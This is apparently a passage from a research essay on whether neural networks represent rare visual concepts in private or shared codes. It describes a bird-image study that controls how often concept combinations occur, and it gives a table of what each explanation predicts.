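*Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a design of this kind for photographs of birds. It uses 24 pairs, each made up of a bird class and a visual concept that also occurs in other classes. For each pair, the training data keep 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the examples, a single example, or none. The class and the concept each still appear without the other, so only their combination becomes rare. The design then tests whether a linear readout can find the concept in new pictures of that class.

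This measures how well each network learns the combination, which would help to tell a missing or noisy concept from a private one, but it doesn't compare networks with each other. Lampinen and colleagues also controlled frequency in their small networks, but they measured how much variance a feature explained within each network. A researcher could test the two arguments directly by training several networks at each frequency and checking whether a map fitted on other concepts also translates this one. If the readout stayed accurate as the concept became rarer but the translation failed, that would be strong evidence for private codes.

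### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected effect on a fixed set of rare concepts when a researcher increases one factor and holds the others constant. Most known outcomes are for whole models or dictionaries, so they don't yet test the predictions for rare concepts.

| What increases | If codes are private | If concepts are shared but hard to align | If both networks learned them noisily | Outcome so far |
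|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pairs | Translation error stays high | Error falls towards zero | Error falls, then levels off | Not measured by concept frequency |
| Training data | Little change | Agreement rises gradually | Agreement rises as errors shrink | Models with more training text agree more on captions |
| Dictionary size | New features have no match in the other network | More rare concepts find a match | More matches, but weak ones | More matches between two models, but generally a smaller share |
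| Model size | Rare concepts stay unmatched | More of them match | Agreement rises if larger models need fewer examples | Copies of larger models agree more; more neurons are shared, but a smaller share |
| Seeds, with averaging over copies | No gain, though each copy handles the concept well | Little gain, since the copies already agree | Clear gain | Predictions of rare tokens differ between seeds; averaging untested |
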